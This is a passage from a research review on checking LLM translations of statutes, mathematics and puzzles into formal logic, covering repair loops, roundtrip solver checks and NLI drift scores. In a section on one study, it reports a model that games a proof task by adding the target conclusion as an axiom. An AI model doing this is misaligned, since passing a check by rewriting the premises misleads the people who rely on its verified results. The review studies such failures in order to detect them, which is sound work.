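Xu and colleagues tested the loop on two sets of mathematics problems in Lean and two sets of reasoning problems in Isabelle, another proof assistant. The reasoning sets were e-SNLI, which contains everyday inferences with explanations, and ProntoQA, which contains artificial logic puzzles. A language model outside the loop judged meaning. The figures are percentages of all problems, averaged over three runs.

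| Test set | Fixed | Broken | First draft correct but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofNet | 32.1% | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| miniF2F | 14.9% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| e-SNLI | 9.7% | 3.7% | 32.3% |
| ProntoQA | 0.0% | 0.2% | 15.5% |

Repair was clearly worthwhile in mathematics, where the prover rejected many first drafts and the checks seldom rejected a correct one. On e-SNLI, about a third of all problems had a correct first draft that some check rejected, and repair broke roughly one in nine of those drafts. The third round of repair broke some correct versions and fixed no incorrect ones.

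Human annotators also labelled 25 problems from each set, chosen to over-represent cases where judges disagreed. They found four problems fixed and two broken in e-SNLI, and none broken in the other sets.

In the first run, Xu and colleagues traced each of 13 losses of meaning to a particular revision. In ten, the checks missed the change. In the other three, the loop kept a revision because it got further with the prover, twice despite a judge's objection. None came from a change that no check covered. The theorem's routes cover every possible break, so all 13 losses had to fit them, and only the split between them is informative. In one e-SNLI problem, a revision meant to complete the reasoning added the premise that somebody was human, which the source did not state, and the judge of statements let it through.

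Formal feedback also caused damage. In the revisions the loop kept, every new objection to a statement's meaning came from a step meant to fix types, syntax or the chain of reasoning. A loop can therefore change what a formula means even if it never uses a semantic score.

The team removed one check at a time to find out what each contributed. In the table, "faithful" means that the prover accepted the output and the outside judge found it faithful.

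| Check removed | ProofNet: passing but wrong | ProofNet: faithful | e-SNLI: passing but wrong | e-SNLI: faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 75.6% | 10.7% | 63.3% |
| Faithfulness of statements | 15.2% | 73.6% | 28.0% | 62.0% |
| Chain of reasoning | 30.4% | 60.4% | 13.0% | 66.0% |
| Types | 28.4% | 61.2% | 10.3% | 62.3% |

The judge of statements is the closest equivalent to a semantic score. Without it, far more wrong outputs passed, but the share of faithful outputs fell by only 1.3 to 2.0 points, which could be chance. The judge mainly made a pass more trustworthy, and one that read the finished outputs and changed nothing could have supplied much of that benefit.

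The usefulness of the check on the chain of reasoning depended on where its verdicts came from. On ProofNet, 95% of the failures it helped to resolve were errors reported by the prover, and removing the check lowered fidelity by 15 points. On e-SNLI, a language model made all of the check's decisions and rejected many correct drafts. Removing the check there raised the pass rate from 50.3% to 64.3% without measurably lowering fidelity.

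Xu and colleagues recorded 70 predictions before these and related runs. Fifty held in direction, 27 of them with statistical significance, and one was contradicted. They also compared their loop with Reflexion, an existing method that revises using prover errors and the model's own reflections, without semantic judges. On ProofNet, Reflexion reached 72.0% fidelity and the full loop 75.6%. On e-SNLI, Reflexion reached 66.3% and the full loop 63.3%. Only the ProofNet difference was significant, and the full loop's prompts also contained hints about library names that Reflexion lacked.

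Damage was much more common in a larger experiment closer to the roundtrip system. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on translating logic, constraint and planning problems into formal languages, with one round of repair. In the baseline, a model reviewed its own translation, listed possible errors and rewrote it. This broke 1,006 of 8,559 correct translations (11.8%) and fixed fewer than it broke.

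The review barely distinguished wrong translations from correct ones. On the logic problems, for the two models where the team measured this, it flagged every wrong translation and 90.6% of the correct ones. The diagnosis step in the roundtrip system of Amrollahi and colleagues is less exposed to this problem because it receives only rules that have failed the solver's check.

Vaccarino and colleagues replaced the review with fixed rules and solver tests, and kept a rewrite only if it reduced the number of diagnosed errors and met some further conditions. Breaks fell to 110 of 8,528, or 1.3%. On the same logic problems, the new diagnosis still flagged 42.6% of correct translations, but the acceptance test rejected 94.6% of the rewrites that would have broken the answer. Adding this test to the self-review helped much less, raising accuracy by 1.1 points on average.

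The safer method's rules and solver tests can't detect an omitted condition if the translation still runs normally, as the paper acknowledges. The shortened school-bus rule is an example. For logic and constraint problems, the experiment also counted a translation as correct if it gave the right answer, which a formula with the wrong meaning can do.

### When does repair stop paying?

Whether repair pays depends on the balance between fixes and breaks. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) gives the exact relation for one round:

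e′ = e × (1 − d × p) + (1 − e) × φ × ρ

where e and e′ are the shares of wrong outputs before and after repair, d is the share of wrong outputs that the check catches, p the share of those that repair fixes, φ the false-alarm rate, and ρ the share of needlessly repaired outputs that end up wrong.

Suppose 93% of 1,000 translations are correct, and a check catches 80% of the errors but raises false alarms on 15% of the correct translations. These rates are similar to those of Sage's gate on labelled data.

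- Of the 70 wrong translations, the check catches 56.
- Of the 930 correct ones, it rejects about 140.
- The system therefore repairs about 196 translations, and 71% of them were correct.

If repair fixes half the caught errors, it gains 28 correct translations. It leaves fewer correct translations than before if it breaks more than 28 of the 140 that were flagged by mistake. That limit is 20% of the 140, but only 3% of all correct translations. The self-review that Vaccarino and colleagues tested broke 11.8% of correct translations, and their own method broke 1.3%. Their translations were less accurate at the start, so their limit would be higher than 3%.

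With the same check and the same success rate, the limit changes quickly with the quality of the translator:

| Correct before repair | Share of repairs spent on correct outputs | Repair stops paying when it breaks more than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | (always pays) |
| 75% | 36% | 89% of them |
| 93% | 71% | 20% of them |
| 98% | 90% | 5% of them |

This helps explain why ATF could tolerate a 40% false-alarm rate on hard problems. It also means that a loop that helped a weak translator can harm a better one, even with the same check and repair prompt. The break rate on e-SNLI, about one in nine, would be acceptable at 93% but not at 98%.

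Repair can work well when the system knows the right answer. In the chemistry study, the system inserted a reference value when it regenerated a claim about a molecular formula. It fixed 97% of the errors it caught, did negligible damage, and cut the error rate from 22% to about 4%. A translator of statutes can't do this because it has no reference formula to insert.

Further rounds of repair can worsen the balance between answers fixed and answers broken. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that when models check and revise their own answers, they become worse at recognising correct answers with each round, so they keep revising more of them. Making the check stricter or more lenient reduced one kind of mistake, accepting wrong answers or rejecting correct ones, but increased the other, and every variant broke more answers than it fixed.

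One remedy is to decide first whether to repair at all, as *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) does for questions about financial documents. The system estimates how much of each draft answer is deficient and returns the draft unedited if the estimate is below a break-even point, so that it edits only where an edit is likely to help.

### Does a false alarm cost only one more round?

Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *FYAN*, are more willing to accept false alarms. Their system, Fyan, translates whole mathematical documents into Lean, and later theorems build on earlier ones. They argue that a false alarm leads to one more round of translation, whereas after a missed error the system freezes the wrong statement, proves it and imports it into later work without checking it again. They therefore want a check that catches as many errors as possible, even if it raises more false alarms.

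Fyan's check matches each part of the source with a part of the Lean statement, and a program then grades the whole statement by its worst match. Zhao and colleagues compared it with a plain language-model judge on 300 statements from ConsistencyCheck, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues released with ReForm. Half were consistent with their source according to the original labels. Fyan's check missed 19 errors and raised 39 false alarms, while the plain judge missed 27 and raised 8.

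Many of those false alarms depend on what counts as the same statement. The team relabelled the benchmark by a stricter standard, which requires a statement to restate its source with no more than obvious conversions. This changed the labels of 56 statements from consistent to inconsistent, including 36 whose equivalence to the source could be shown only with an argument. By the new labels, Fyan's check raised 10 false alarms and missed 46 errors, while the plain judge raised no false alarms and missed 75 errors. Sending back a statement for repair when it is equivalent but hard to recognise as such may well improve it.

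The argument that missed errors do more harm than false alarms is convincing for errors that would spread through a library. But it depends on correct statements staying correct after revision, and on e-SNLI and in the self-review experiment they often did not. If the check misses an error that revision introduced, the false alarm has caused the silent error that Zhao and colleagues most want to avoid.

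Fyan rechecks every revised statement, which should catch much of the damage. By the stricter labels, its check misses 22% of errors. If one needless revision in ten broke a statement, and the check missed 22% of those breaks, about 2% of false alarms would end in an undetected error. The real figure could be higher, because the model writes the revision to satisfy the check. On e-SNLI, the checks had missed all eight traced breaks.

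Fyan can also handle a doubtful statement without rewriting it. For some differences from the source, a developer can keep the statement if the system proves in Lean that it implies a second statement, written to follow the source closely. The semantic check must then approve that second statement. Because the original is unchanged, a false alarm requires an extra proof but cannot damage the translation.

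## What did the score reveal when it was left alone?

The repair loop never used the NLI score, so Amrollahi and colleagues could use it afterwards to test the solver's verdict. Rules that still failed after repair drifted about twice as often as rules that passed. But 57 of the 80 drifting rules had passed, so passing did not rule out drift. Repair raised the number of passing rules by almost half, and the share of them that drifted stayed the same.

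### The solver's verdict against drift

A rule counts as drifted if the NLI model classes its back-translation as Unrelated to the original or as a Contradiction. The table pools the results of diagnosed repair for both models and both statutes, so nearly every rule appears twice, once for each model.

| Solver's verdict | No drift | Drift | Total | Share with drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 321 | 57 | 378 | 15.1% |
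| Failed | 52 | 23 | 75 | 30.7% |

Failing rules drifted more often in all four combinations, by a factor of between 1.45 and 2.52:

| Rules and model | Drift among passing rules | Drift among failing rules | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 12 of 128 (9.4%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 1.45 |
| Traffic, GPT | 17 of 124 (13.7%) | 9 of 26 (34.6%) | 2.52 |
| Wildlife, Claude | 16 of 66 (24.2%) | 5 of 11 (45.5%) | 1.88 |
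| Wildlife, GPT | 12 of 60 (20.0%) | 6 of 16 (37.5%) | 1.88 |

The separate ratios are unreliable because so few rules failed. For Claude on traffic rules, three of the 22 failing rules drifted, and two would have matched the rate among passing rules. The pooled difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although counting the same rules under two models makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

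Repair could have created this difference by fixing the easy rules and leaving the hard ones in the failing group. Amrollahi and colleagues therefore made the same comparison before any repair. Drift was already more common among failing rules (47 of 195, or 24.1%) than among passing ones (39 of 258, or 15.1%).

The drift rate depended about as much on the statute as on the verdict. After repair, 22.2% of passing wildlife rules drifted, compared with 25.0% of failing traffic rules. Wildlife rules may be harder to translate, or the NLI model may be less accurate on their wording. Either way, a drift rate means little unless it is compared with the rate for other rules from the same statute.

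### When the solver and the NLI score disagree

If the NLI model is right about the 57 rules that passed but drifted, a developer would wrongly trust them. Each rule's second formula matches its first, so the back-translation probably conveyed what the first formula contains. If that English differs in meaning from the statute, the error is most likely in the first formula. But the NLI model may also have misjudged a sentence that was accurate but clumsy. A human annotator read 14 passing formulas from the Claude runs and found a detail wrong in only one, so many of the 57 may be false alarms.

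Another 52 rules failed without drifting, and the NLI model rated 27 of them Equivalent. The meaning of those 27 seems to have survived as far as the back-translation. A fault in re-formalisation, like the one in the fire-hose rule before its repair, does not affect the NLI score. If the first formula is right, a failure caused by such a fault is a false alarm about the translation the developer wants to use.

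The first formula may still be wrong for some of these 52 rules, if the model restored a missing condition from memory during back-translation. In those cases, the solver's warning is correct and the NLI score is misleading.

The absence of drift also doesn't guarantee that a rule kept its full meaning. Among the 321 passing rules without drift, the NLI model rated only 166 Equivalent. In 120 others it found entailment in one direction only, which does not count as drift. The shortened school-bus rule would belong to this group. A rule that lost a condition could therefore appear in the "no drift" column even if the NLI model made no mistakes.

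### How does a roundtrip settle on a wrong formula?

A formula is stable if back-translation and re-formalisation return an equivalent formula. The roundtrip check tests only for stability. The shortened school-bus rule is wrong but stable, because the back-translation repeats the omission, and further rounds of the same translations would keep returning the shortened rule.

Accurate later translations would let any first formula pass, right or wrong. A pass is evidence of fidelity only because wrong formulas are harder to reproduce. They may lead to awkward English, or the model may "correct" them from memory on the way back. By Bayes' rule,

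odds of fidelity after a pass = odds before × P(pass if faithful) / P(pass if unfaithful)

The study's counts give a rough value for the last factor if we use the absence of drift as a proxy for fidelity. Before repair, 219 of the 367 rules without drift passed (60%), as did 39 of the 86 rules with drift (45%). A pass therefore multiplied the odds that a rule had not drifted by about 1.3. The true factor for fidelity could be larger, because random errors in the NLI score would reduce the measured difference between the two groups.

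Some wrong formulas are stable because a symbol has an unexpected meaning in the formal language. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The statement is false but still compiles. A back-translation would probably use the same words as the line above, and re-formalisation would probably return the same code. An NLI model would be unlikely to flag a mismatch, because many textbooks state the theorem in nearly those words.

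An attempt to prove the statement would expose this error, since Lean would reject every proof. Xena applies similar reasoning to the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has proved in Lean. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and according to the post, the existence of a proof is by far the strongest evidence that they are right. But a proof would not expose a mistranslation that is true but weaker than the original. Statutes cannot be tested this way at all, because nobody can prove a traffic rule.

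Zhang and colleagues found a similar error in the output of their translation agent. In the original, a nonempty set of invertible matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean version leaves out "invertible". Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition but does not contain the identity. One of the two model judges and one of the three human reviewers gave this translation 10 out of 10.

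*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical statements in Lean, sorts such mistakes by their origin. Some come from Lean's grammar, as when missing brackets change what an expression means. Others come from Lean's definitions, such as natural numbers that include 0 and subtraction on them that stops at 0, so that 3 − 5 = 0. Others are ordinary mistranslations, such as wrong quantifiers and missing hypotheses. The benchmark also records errors that were already in the source, which a faithful translation would keep. A roundtrip is least likely to catch the errors that come from Lean's definitions, because a model that gets a definition wrong will probably get it wrong in both directions.

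### Which rules resisted repair?

Diagnosed repair and both simpler methods failed to fix 26 different rules in at least one of the four combinations. Amrollahi and colleagues read these rules and found four patterns. The examples here are invented.

- **Missing vocabulary.** The schema has no predicate for what the rule describes, so the two formalisations use different substitutes.
- **Compound conditions.** A rule for vehicles that are "oversized or towing and travelling at night" can mean (oversized ∨ towing) ∧ night or oversized ∨ (towing ∧ night), where ∨ stands for "or". The two formalisations group the conditions differently.
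- **Exceptions.** A rule says that the duty to stop does not apply on the far side of a divided road. The back-translation turns this into a positive statement about drivers on the far side, and re-formalisation then gives them the duty that the rule removes.
- **Thresholds that depend on something else.** A speed limit is 30 in town and 60 elsewhere. The translations keep a number and lose the condition that determines which number applies.

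Amrollahi and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the structure of the rules rather than the number of repair rounds. This conclusion fits the last three patterns better than the first, since a developer can add the missing predicates to a schema.

These patterns also suggest which passing rules are worth rechecking. A rule with a variable speed limit fails only if its two formulas differ. If the first formula omits the condition and the later steps repeat the omission, the rule passes. The solver therefore does not detect cases where a hard construction causes the same error in both formulas.

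### Did repair buy agreement at the cost of meaning?

The solver's verdict is itself a proxy, and the repair loop optimises it. Repair could raise the number of passes by making formulas easier to reproduce, for instance by leaving out an awkward exception. If so, drift should be more common among rules that passed only after repair than among those that passed without it.

The published counts are enough for a test. The loop never changes a rule that passes at the start, so the 39 drifting rules among the 258 that passed initially are still in the final set. Subtracting the initial counts from the final ones gives the figures for the rules that passed only after repair.

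| Group | Rules | With drift | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed before repair | 258 | 39 | 15.1% |
| Passed only after repair | 120 | 18 | 15.0% |
| All passing rules after repair | 378 | 57 | 15.1% |

By this measure, repair increased agreement without a loss of meaning, but it did little to improve meaning. Across all 453 results, the pass rate rose from 57.0% to 83.4%, while the number of drifting rules fell only from 86 to 80. This is what one would expect if many repairs removed false alarms and left the first formula unchanged.

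The same subtraction is possible for the two simpler methods:

| Method | Passed only after repair | Of these, with drift | Drift across all 453 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 79 | 19 (24.1%) | 89 |
| Regeneration | 94 | 21 (22.3%) | 87 |
| Diagnosed repair | 120 | 18 (15.0%) | 80 |

Rules that passed after a blind retry drifted about as often as failing rules had before repair. The mathematics of repeated attempts predicts roughly this, because retrying until two formulas match will sometimes produce a match on the wrong meaning. The groups were small, so the gap between diagnosed repair and the other two methods could be due to chance.

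The result for diagnosed repair has several limits.

The first is sample size. The difference between 15.1% and 15.0% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the test could have missed a moderate increase in drift.

The groups also contain different rules. Ideally, we would follow each rule through repair and check whether its meaning changed, but the published tables do not give the original drift of the 120 repaired rules separately from that of the 75 that never passed. Among all 195 rules that failed at first, drift fell from 47 to 41, but gains in some rules could hide losses of meaning in others. Amrollahi and colleagues have released their data, so someone could make the comparison rule by rule.

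Many repairs could not have changed the score, because the NLI result stays the same when the system rewrites only the second formula. Such repairs add nothing to a test of whether rewriting damages meaning, and they made up more than half of Claude's. GPT's results are more relevant because GPT usually rewrote the first formula. Of the 41 rules that passed only after GPT's repairs, 7 drifted (17.1%), compared with 22 of the 143 that had passed at the start (15.4%). The difference is small, but with only 41 rules, the true rate after repair could be from about 9% to 31%.

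Finally, the test would miss exceptions dropped during repair, which might be the most worrying damage. A rule that has lost an exception may still entail the original, in which case the NLI model should detect no drift.

Even this modest evidence depends on the NLI score having been kept out of the repair loop. If rules had also needed to be free of drift to leave the loop, 0% of the 120 would show drift by construction, whether repair had corrected the formulas or only polished the English.

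### Compiler feedback in Lean gave a different result

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison in mathematics, with the Lean compiler in place of the solver. GPT-5.2 translated the same 227 statements with and without compiler feedback, and had no other tools. The researchers accepted a translation if it compiled and two model judges both rated it faithful.

| | Compiled | Accepted | Compiled but rejected | Rejected share of compiled |
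|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 54 | 45 | 9 | 17% |
| Compiler feedback | 203 | 127 | 76 | 37% |

Feedback improved the output overall, nearly tripling the number of accepted translations, but compilation became a worse sign of fidelity. With feedback, 149 more translations compiled and only 82 more were accepted. In the roundtrip study, by contrast, the share of suspect passes stayed at 15.1%.

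The difference between the two kinds of feedback may explain some of the contrast. A compiler error concerns the formula that the developer wants to keep, and deleting or trivialising the offending condition can clear the error. In the roundtrip, deleting a condition from only one of the two formulas makes them differ, so this shortcut works only if both formulas lose the condition. The measures also differ. Zhang and colleagues had judges read the formula itself, whereas the NLI model receives only English and the drift categories miss many partial losses. A finer measure might have shown an increase in the roundtrip study too.

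In one rejected translation, a condition is present in the code but has no effect. Under the original theorem, a function has a logarithm if and only if it is never zero and sends every loop in its domain to a loop that can shrink to a point. The Lean version introduces an arbitrary loop, never uses it, and requires only that some loop can shrink to a point. A loop that stays at one point always satisfies this, so the second condition is always true.

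Adding search tools to compiler feedback reduced the number of compiled but rejected translations from 76 to 57, with little change in the number accepted. In the versions with compiler feedback, 82.9% of runs that finished within two steps produced an accepted translation, compared with 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24 steps. Longer runs probably involve harder statements, so the extra steps may not have caused the errors. A developer could still use the step count to decide which translations to review.

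Across the eight systems in the main comparison, the gap between the compilation rate and the acceptance rate ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. Gemini-2.5-Pro without tools had the smallest gap, but few of its translations compiled, so a small gap is not necessarily a good sign.

For the newest models tested, the gap between the share of translations that compiled and the share the judge accepted mostly reflects the judge's mistakes. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, and GPT-5.2 as judge accepted 83.3% for each. A closer review of the 54 rejected translations classified only 4 as real errors. However, Claude Opus 5.5 did the first stage of that review, including the review of its own translations, and nobody reviewed the accepted translations. Both models' training data may also have included the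 textbooks. Even so, the large gap found with GPT-5.2's agent should not be taken as typical of current models on textbook mathematics.

In research mathematics, the mismatch can be simpler. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of the theorems it published in October 2026, and Xena reports that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, so the code is incomplete rather than mistranslated. But a reader who knew only that the code compiled could not tell that the paper's main theorem was missing from it.

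A formal proof can also match the theorem without matching the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the Lean code for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the proof in ordinary mathematical language. Such a mismatch means that Lean has checked a different argument from the one on paper, though the formal proof can still be valid. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how often a translator will misread ordinary theorems or statutes.

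### Consistent answers that are still wrong

Logic puzzles are a cleaner test because they have known answers. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) gave two models 303 problems in English. Each model had to turn the premises into Lean axioms and then prove or refute a conclusion. When a model did both steps in one pass, between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled, and the team found no systematic pattern of models distorting the premises to obtain a proof.

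With the work split into two stages, the models failed in different ways. GPT-5 added axioms during the proof stage in 107 cases, most often the conclusion it was supposed to prove. A program could find these by comparing the axioms before and after that stage. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever changed the axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises at the start. In one problem, it translated a premise about winning at a place as one about winning an event, which was the conclusion. Everything after that was consistent with the mistranslation, so comparing the stages did not reveal it. This is the Lean counterpart of a wrong formula that survives the roundtrip.

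A model judge did not reliably catch changes in meaning. In another problem, DeepSeek-R1 changed "a design by Max" to a design that Max adores. Its reasoning mentioned the substitution, but the judge missed it.

When contracts are translated into logic, a solver's answers can be correct for the formulas but often wrong for the text. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five models translate clauses from real non-disclosure agreements into logic. The solver Z3 then decided whether each clause entailed a given claim, contradicted it or did neither. The results matched the human labels in 74.5% of cases with the best translator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 42.1% to 60.3% with the other four. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 48%.

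Some of these errors come from faulty solver code, and others from assumptions that the text does not state. For instance, one clause limits the use of information to the purpose for which it was disclosed. It bans all purposes not stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. If a translator adds that assumption to the formula, Z3 will correctly derive a conclusion that the clause alone does not support. People found these cases hard too. Two annotators disagreed on 19% of the labels, mostly about whether a claim followed or needed a further assumption.

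Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, studied a related failure in conversations where a user adds requirements over four to ten turns and the model must keep a schedule or seating plan that satisfies them all. The system also keeps a ledger, a formal list of the requirements so far. If the ledger records that Bob is unavailable on Tuesday and the model later puts him on Tuesday, the ledger is still consistent, so a solver that checks only the ledger finds nothing wrong. Kawada calls this satisfiable drift, a term that does not refer to an NLI score. The solver can detect the error exactly if it also compares the answer with the ledger.

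Kawada tested four open-weight models on 816 problems. When a check failed, the system asked for a new answer up to twice. If the ledger contradicted itself, the request included a minimal set of conflicting requirements. If the answer broke the ledger, the model was told only that there was a conflict. Accuracy rose by between 1.8 and 15.0 points over the best method without this repair. The remaining errors were almost entirely of one kind:

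| Model | Answer broke a consistent ledger | Ledger contradicted itself |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3,970 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3,438 | 66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,774 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2,115 | 2 |

Satisfiable drift therefore made up between 98.1% and 100% of the errors left after repair. Few contradictions remained, but repair explains little of that, because they were rare throughout. During the runs, the checks found a contradictory ledger 212 times for Qwen3-32B and at most four times for any other model. They found answers that violated a consistent ledger thousands of times for every model.

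The experiment covers only three kinds of puzzle with precise requirements, and it includes no leading closed models. But it does show that a consistency check reveals little when nearly all the errors lie between the formal record and the answer. In Kawada's puzzles, the remedy is one more query to the solver. For a statute, the corresponding query would compare a formula with an English sentence, which no solver can do.

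## How far can a score that is often wrong be trusted as a diagnostic?

When the NLI model flags a passing rule as drifted, it is probably wrong at least half the time, so a developer should not reject a translation because of one bad score. But the flags can still help people find faulty formulas, and a difference in flag rates between two groups can be informative if the model errs about equally often in both.

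### What did a human reader find?

Amrollahi and colleagues had one author, trained in formal methods, check 25 formulas from the Claude runs. The annotator saw each rule and its formula but not the solver's verdict. A formula with a minor fault was mostly right but had one detail wrong, such as a bound or a qualifier.

| Solver's verdict | Formulas read | Faithful | Minor fault | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
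| Passed | 14 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Failed | 11 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

Faults were more common among failing rules (27%) than among passing ones (7%). But even if the verdict were unrelated to faithfulness, a gap at least this large in that direction would appear about one time in five with so few formulas. Most of the failing rules had a faithful formula, which fits the earlier evidence that many failures arise in the later translation steps.

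The NLI model flagged 15.1% of passing rules, about twice the share in which the annotator found a fault. If about 7% of passing rules are faulty, 53% of the flags are false alarms even if the model catches every fault, and 62% are false alarms if it catches 80% of them.

With only fourteen formulas, the true share of faulty formulas among passing rules could be anywhere from 0.2% to 34%, so this count alone cannot rule out that every flag is right. The severity of the faults is better evidence, because a flag means that the back-translation contradicts the rule or seems unrelated to it. That would normally take a serious error, and the annotator found none. If every flagged rule had a seriously wrong formula, a random sample with the same mix of traffic and wildlife rules would contain about two such formulas, and the chance of finding none would be about 9%.

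"Half or more" is therefore a best guess. The published results don't include a rule-by-rule comparison of the annotator's judgements with the NLI categories, which would have measured the false alarms directly. A second annotator might also have disagreed with the first, as the reviewers in the audit by Zhang and colleagues often disagreed with each other.

### Why does the NLI model misjudge rules?

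The NLI model was trained on MultiNLI, and models trained on that collection tend to rely on shared words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found a likely cause in the training data. Assuming that a sentence entails any other sentence made up of its words gives the right answer in 2,158 examples and the wrong answer in only 261. The researchers then tested four models trained on MultiNLI on sentences written so that this shortcut fails. The models were right less than 10% of the time on most of these, although guessing would have been right half the time.

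One of the test patterns resembles a rule that has lost its condition. "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" does not entail "The lawyer danced", but BERT, the most advanced of the four models, got every example of this kind wrong. An NLI model with the same weakness would label a duty to stop when the signal is on as entailing a duty to stop always. The reverse entailment is valid, so the model could find entailment in both directions and rate the shortened school-bus rule Equivalent.

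In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) measured how accuracy depends on overlap, the share of the second sentence's words that also occur in the first. They trained BERT and the related model RoBERTa on MultiNLI and tested them on another dataset.

| Overlap | BERT, entailment holds | BERT, it does not | RoBERTa, entailment holds | RoBERTa, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
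| 100% | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| Above 0% but under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |

The bias towards entailment appears only when every word is shared. Dropping a condition and changing nothing else produces that kind of pair, so the omission the solver misses is also among the hardest for an NLI model to detect.

When two texts share few words, the models make the opposite mistake and reject many true entailments. This can affect back-translations because they often use the schema's predicate names instead of the statute's wording. Rajaee and colleagues found that existing methods for reducing overlap bias did little to prevent these false rejections.

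The roundtrip study used BART-large. Nobody has measured that model's error rates on statutes, so these figures show the likely kinds of mistake, not their frequency. Switching to a large language model may not remove these mistakes. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted all the nouns from the test sentences. On MultiNLI, every system that answered directly, whatever its size, kept 36% to 72% of its advantage over chance, although the sentences had lost much of their meaning. Only a model that reasons before it answers departed from this pattern.

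Wordy back-translations are probably another source of false alarms, because the NLI model often treats their extra words as extra conditions. The Strengthened category was more common among passing rules (21.7%) than among failing ones (15.5%). Amrollahi and colleagues attribute this difference to wordiness, but they didn't test the explanation, for example by shortening the English and scoring it again.

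The wildlife results show that a rating below Equivalent is often a false alarm. After diagnosed repair, the NLI model rated 55% of passing traffic rules Equivalent but only 21% of passing wildlife rules. The annotator read six passing wildlife formulas and judged at least five faithful. These six came from the Claude run, where the NLI model rated 24% of passing wildlife rules Equivalent. If only the rules rated Equivalent had faithful formulas, the chance of finding at least five faithful formulas in a random sample of six would be about 0.4%.

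### Does the result depend on how drift is defined?

These false alarms are a good reason to use a narrow definition of drift, but Amrollahi and colleagues chose theirs after seeing the results. They compared all six NLI categories and kept Unrelated and Contradiction because only those two "discriminate cleanly" between passing and failing rules. They then reported that failing rules drift more. Picking the categories that best separate two groups will produce some gap even if the categories are pure noise.

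The published counts make it possible to try other definitions. The table pools all the repair experiments, so each rule appears about seven times.

| What counts as drift | Passing rules | Failing rules | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction only | 6.1% | 13.2% | 2.16 |
| Contradiction or Unrelated (the study's choice) | 16.2% | 28.7% | 1.78 |
| Everything except Equivalent and Strengthened | 35.8% | 46.1% | 1.29 |
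| Everything except Equivalent | 57.6% | 61.6% | 1.07 |

The gap almost disappears under the broadest definition. On wildlife rules alone it reverses, as 80.2% of passing rules fall short of Equivalent, compared with 74.4% of failing ones.

The narrow definition, which counts only Contradiction and Unrelated as mismatches, still holds when it is chosen on one set of rules and tested on another. If the researchers had looked only at the traffic rules, these two labels would again have stood out, with a combined rate of 13.1% among passing rules and 24.1% among failing ones. On the wildlife rules, which would have played no part in the choice, the same definition gives 21.8% and 40.0%. In both sets the rate among failing rules is 1.83 times the rate among passing rules, so the link between failing and severe mismatch is unlikely to result only from how the definition was chosen. But the headline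 figure applies only to severe mismatches. The data show little or no link between lesser changes of meaning and the solver's verdict.

### How accurate are language models as judges?

A developer could replace the NLI model with a language model that reads the formula itself. Chen and colleagues had experts label 859 pairs of mathematical statements and Lean translations for ConsistencyCheck, the benchmark released with ReForm. The best judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro, was right 85.8% of the time, and Qwen3-235B, which did most of the judging for ReForm, was right 82.9%. Qwen3-235B's precision and recall imply that it rejected about 12% of the faithful translations and accepted about 25% of the wrong ones.

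People make many mistakes on this task too. While labelling, the experts found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written Lean statements in miniF2F and 38.5% of those in ProofNet.

A judge's accuracy also depends on how strictly the labels define "the same statement". When Zhao and colleagues labelled 300 of the pairs more strictly, the accuracy of their plain language-model judge fell from 88.3% to 75.0%, although its verdicts had not changed.

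Accuracy on one kind of text may not carry over to another. In *MathAtlas*, Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) labelled 200 translations of definitions and statements from graduate textbooks. They chose the sample to balance faithful and unfaithful cases, so guessing would be right about half the time.

| Judge | ConsistencyCheck | Graduate definitions | Graduate statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.9% | 76.0% | 61.0% |
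| CriticLean-32B | 82.6% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.1% | 86.0% | 80.0% |
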